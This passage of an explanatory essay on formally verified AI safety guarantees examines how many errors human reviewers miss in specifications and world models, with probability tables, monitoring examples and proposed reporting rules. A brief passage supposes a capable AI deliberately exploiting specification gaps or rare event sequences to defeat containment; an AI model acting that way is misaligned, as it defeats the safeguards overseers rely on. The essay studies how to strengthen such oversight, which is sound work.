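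At these rates, a person has to judge every finding. Browning and colleagues organised their audit of the *Annals* statements this way, running Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again. The models saved their suggestions separately for people to review. The paper doesn't give the number of suggestions the team rejected, so it is unclear how much expert time it took to find the 11 faulty statements.

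People wrote those statements, so the models' reviews were fairly independent. An AI reviewer of machine-written statements may share the generator's misunderstandings. Suppose 20 of 100 statements are wrong and the reviewer catches 87% of the errors. If it is equally good at catching all of them, it misses two or three. If half the errors come from a misunderstanding it shares with the generator, it misses those ten and one or two others. Using a model from a different developer may help, but OpenAI's and Google's models both accepted the translation that misused `HasSum`.

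A reviewer can rely less on the AI's judgement by asking it for evidence that Lean can check, such as a counterexample. Che and colleagues plan to have models propose tests for the kernel to run, to catch statements that are true but about the wrong thing. Lean can confirm that a statement fails at n = 0, but a person still has to decide whether the textbook meant to include 0.

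## How much can a safety guarantee rest on human review?

A safety guarantee depends on every statement, equation and parameter behind it, so it may not be enough for reviewers to find most of the errors. Proponents of such guarantees differ on how much reviewers should check.

### What people would audit

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, ask relatively little of human reviewers. AI would discover the algorithms, write the code and prove that the code meets its specification. People would stay in charge of the specification, with an advanced AI helping them to include every desirable property. AI would have no part in writing the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro think some valuable specifications are easy to write, such as one saying that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

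Even when a security requirement is a short sentence, a reviewer has to know what its formal version counts as access. If it covers only the login screen, an attacker could still get in through a password reset. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have also broken into some formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

David Dalrymple wanted extensive human review in the original thesis (2024) of the ARIA programme he then directed. The mathematical models would serve as a "root of trust", so teams of people would have to audit them, and people would have to be able to understand the modelling language. People would also review every change to the models and specifications. AI assistants would help write both, supervised by subject experts who need not be mathematicians.

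ARIA has since broadened the programme's tools and narrowed its applications. It dropped a planned funding call for physical systems, and its programme page now describes eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. ARIA says it changed course because AI was advancing faster than expected, so the change is not evidence that people tried and failed to audit large models.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, hopes that a small team will be able to audit the work of a much larger number of AI agents. Tools would help by showing the team edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That is a weaker goal, because two parts of a water-system model could agree and both be wrong, for example if both used a tank's diameter as its base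 area.

None of these documents estimates what share of the errors the auditors would find.

### Too uncertain or too large to check

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very difficult to obtain models and starting data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification but thinks that many papers substantially overclaim.

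Uncertainty and size cause different problems for a reviewer. If nobody knows the right theory, even careful reading will not reveal that the model uses the wrong one. In a large model, a competent reviewer might be able to recognise any error they see but still not find them all.

Some applications that Dalrymple and colleagues propose have both problems. A medical adviser would need a model of the human body, and a system for stabilising the climate would need a model of the climate. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write accurate enough models of human users, economies or ecosystems by hand. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

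Dalrymple's 2024 thesis recommends starting in fields where scientists broadly agree and can measure what they need. This answers much of Dickson's objection but doesn't solve the problem of size, because Dalrymple preferred problems whose difficulty comes from "a lot of moving parts".

Problems in cybersecurity are better defined, and there is some evidence that verification works there. Ammann cites a project in which formally verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA's 2026 funding call also had one track for building verified components and another for attacking them. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the call, *ARIA*, gives a budget of £2 million to £3 million for the attackers. The attackers may find a missing assumption that people reading the specification would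 overlook.

Modellers can also make a model conservative, so that it allows more behaviours than the real system will show. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing a person by a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for all of them. Reviewers then only have to judge whether the set is wide enough.

Suppose the model of the water tank assumes nothing about the drain except that water never flows back in through it. At worst, the drain is blocked and the surge of 6 m³/min raises the level by 7.6 metres a minute. Starting from 2 metres, the level stays below 4 metres if the surge lasts no more than 15 seconds. Reviewers no longer have to check the drain coefficient or the outflow equation, though they must still check the base area, the starting level, the largest possible inflow and the specification. But the operator must limit surges to 15 seconds, even though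 the real tank could safely take a surge of 32 seconds.

Monitoring can catch some errors after deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues propose watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and, if any appear, switching to a trustworthy backup system. Six seconds into the surge, the model whose code divides by the diameter predicts a level of 2.38 metres, while a gauge in the real tank would read 2.48 metres. A monitor that triggers when the two differ by more than 5 cm could stop the inflow more than 25 seconds before the water would have reached 4 metres.

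The same monitor would not catch the faulty alarm clause. The model is correct in that case, so the level would match its predictions even as it rose past 4 metres. Monitoring is also too late when the first sign of an error is the harm itself, as it might be if a DNA synthesiser made a pathogen.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. But people might not be able to read the model such a system uses, and that model only needs to predict the results of one plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

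Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. In other safety-critical industries, developers must list their assumptions so that regulators can challenge them. This is an advantage, but people can read an assumption without questioning it, as two of the three reviewers did with `HasSum`.

### The chance that no error remains

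Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including any remaining doubt about the world model in the guarantee. If the model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a system proved safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps and an ε of one in a thousand, that lower bound is 37%. Someone has to estimate ε, because it doesn't come from the proof.

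It makes more sense to count the errors that reviewers miss by item, because a wrong divisor is there from the first step. Suppose people review k items, such as definitions, equations and fitted values (k is no longer the drain coefficient). Each item is wrong with probability r, and reviewers find and correctly repair any given error with probability d. An item is still wrong after review if it was wrong to begin with and the reviewers missed the error, which has probability r(1 − d). If the items are independent, the chance that all k are right is

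(1 − r(1 − d))ᵏ

When 5% of the items are wrong before review, the formula gives these chances that no error remains:

| Detection rate d | 10 items | 50 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 86% | 47% | 5% |
| 90% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

If reviewers found 70% of the errors, 200 items would still contain three errors on average after review. In the experiments with known errors, individual reviewers mostly found between 30% and 65% of them.

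Audits of reviewed work directly measure r(1 − d), the rate of errors that remain after review. At least 14% of the statements in the FormalConjectures sample were unfaithful despite expert review. At that rate, the chance that ten statements are all faithful is at most 22%.

Such figures can be far larger than the probability in the proof. One example specification in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis requires a chance below 1 in 10,000 that an AI controller harms someone who would otherwise have been unharmed. If there is a 10% chance that the model or the specification contains a residual error, and any such error could invalidate the proof, the developer can promise only that the risk is no more than about 10%. The actual risk may be far lower, because many errors do no harm. But to reduce the chance of a residual error among 200 items to 1 in 10,000, with r at 5%, reviewers could miss no more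 than one error in 100,000.

### When the assumptions fail

Errors are often not independent, because one misunderstanding can affect many items. Suppose the 200 items form ten groups of 20, and each group relies on one definition that makes the whole group right or wrong. With d at 70%, an average of three wrong items still remain after review, but the chance that none remain rises from 5% to 86%. Each wrong definition the reviewers miss leaves 20 items wrong.

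The chance that at least one error remains is at most the sum of the chances for the individual items, kr(1 − d), however the errors are related. With d at 99%, that sum is 10%, so the chance of no residual error is at least 90%. With d at 70%, the sum is 3, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. The chance of no residual error could be anywhere from 0 to 98.5%.

The detection rate, d, also has to be measured on errors like those that actually occur. In the earlier example of six easy defects and four hard ones, a test seeded with only easy defects would put d at 90%, which implies a 37% chance that no errors remain in 200 items after review. The true average detection rate is 60%, which lowers that chance to 2%.

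Better AI systems would lower the error rate r, but reviewers might then become less alert. If r fell from 5% to 0.5% and the detection rate d stayed at 70%, the chance that no errors remain in 200 items after review would rise from 5% to 74%. If d fell to 40% because errors had become rare, the chance would still rise to 55%.

If only one error in ten could break the guarantee and reviewers found 70% of these dangerous errors, there would be a 74% chance that none remained. But dangerous errors may be harder to find than the rest, particularly if they weaken a specification in a way that looks natural. If reviewers found only 20% of them, the chance would be 45%.

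Whether an error is dangerous also depends on what might exploit it. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. A capable system could also exploit a gap in a specification by deliberately choosing a sequence of events that would happen by chance only once in a million runs. It is therefore more reasonable to dismiss minor errors in a water tank's specification than in one meant to contain such a system.

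### Letting scientists choose the abstractions

In one proposal, scientists decide what to model and in how much detail, while AI writes the formal version and fits it to data. Under ARIA's 2024 Safeguarded AI thesis, AI systems would extract parameters from spreadsheets, drawings and charts, and take mathematical models from scientific papers. They would also propose corrections to make the data consistent and plausible. ARIA later cancelled the work on training specialised systems for the programme because Dalrymple expected many of the necessary abilities to appear soon anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025).

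The scientists know best what the model is for, which helps them notice wrong conclusions. A hydraulic engineer who wanted the level to stay below 4 metres at all times would probably object if told that the theorem covers only the times when the alarm is on. The engineer would also reject a predicted level of 40 metres. But someone can know what a model is for without being able to read its code, and faulty output can look reasonable even to experts, as it did to Hatton's geoscientists.

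In practice, the AI system also makes some of the scientific choices. To formalize the tank, it has to decide what happens when the tank overflows, even if the engineer never mentioned overflow. Estima, which had an AI system rebuild a health economic model for NICE, attributed most of the discrepancy to such choices. Automatic corrections to the data could also remove useful clues. If the system smoothed out a sudden change in the tank's level caused by someone opening a second valve, the engineer would have less reason to suspect the fitted drain coefficient.

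The engineer could contribute more before seeing the formal artifacts, by writing down runs that the specification must forbid, results the model must give in simple cases, and a plausible range for each parameter. A second person who can read the code would then check it against what the engineer wrote. The AI system should also list the choices it made that the engineer had not specified. Ammann wants tools that show people which decisions they need to make and where choices came from. Nobody appears to have measured how many errors such a team would find.

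### What a developer would have to report

A regulator who reads that "experts reviewed the specification" learns almost nothing about how many errors are left. To make human review count as evidence, a developer would have to report enough for others to estimate k, r and d:

| What to report | What others could judge from it |
|---|---|
| Every item the guarantee depends on, including library definitions, and the version that reviewers approved | How many items could be wrong, and whether any changed after review |
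| Which items no person read | How much rests on automated checks alone |
| Who reviewed each item, what they knew about the subject and the formal language, and how long they spent | Whether anyone understood both the purpose and the text |
| Whether reviewers first saw a proof result, an AI explanation or another review | How independent their judgements were |
| How many seeded defects of each kind reviewers found and missed, and how many false alarms they raised | The detection rate, and how far to trust an objection |
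| Errors found before, during and after review | How often items were wrong, and a minimum for what reviewers missed |
| The evidence for each assumption, and what the system does if monitoring shows that it is false | Which errors could still cause harm |

The seeded defects should include specifications that are too weak but have a valid proof, since a proof checker will not filter those out. Reviewers should not know which items contain seeded defects.

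A small test would leave d very uncertain. If reviewers found 14 of 20 seeded defects, the 95% confidence interval for d would run from about 48% to 85%. For 200 items with r at 5%, the chance of no residual error would then be between 0.5% and 22%. To show with 95% confidence that d is at least 99%, reviewers would have to find 299 seeded defects without missing any. A developer could combine results from several projects to reach that number, but only if the reviewers and the kinds of error were similar.

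Reducing the number of items that people have to get right may be more practical. With ten items instead of 200, a detection rate of 70% gives an 86% chance that no error remains. The developer would have to show that the other 190 items no longer affect the guarantee and had not just been moved into a library that nobody checked. Someone outside the company should choose the seeded defects, because the developer would benefit from planting easy ones.
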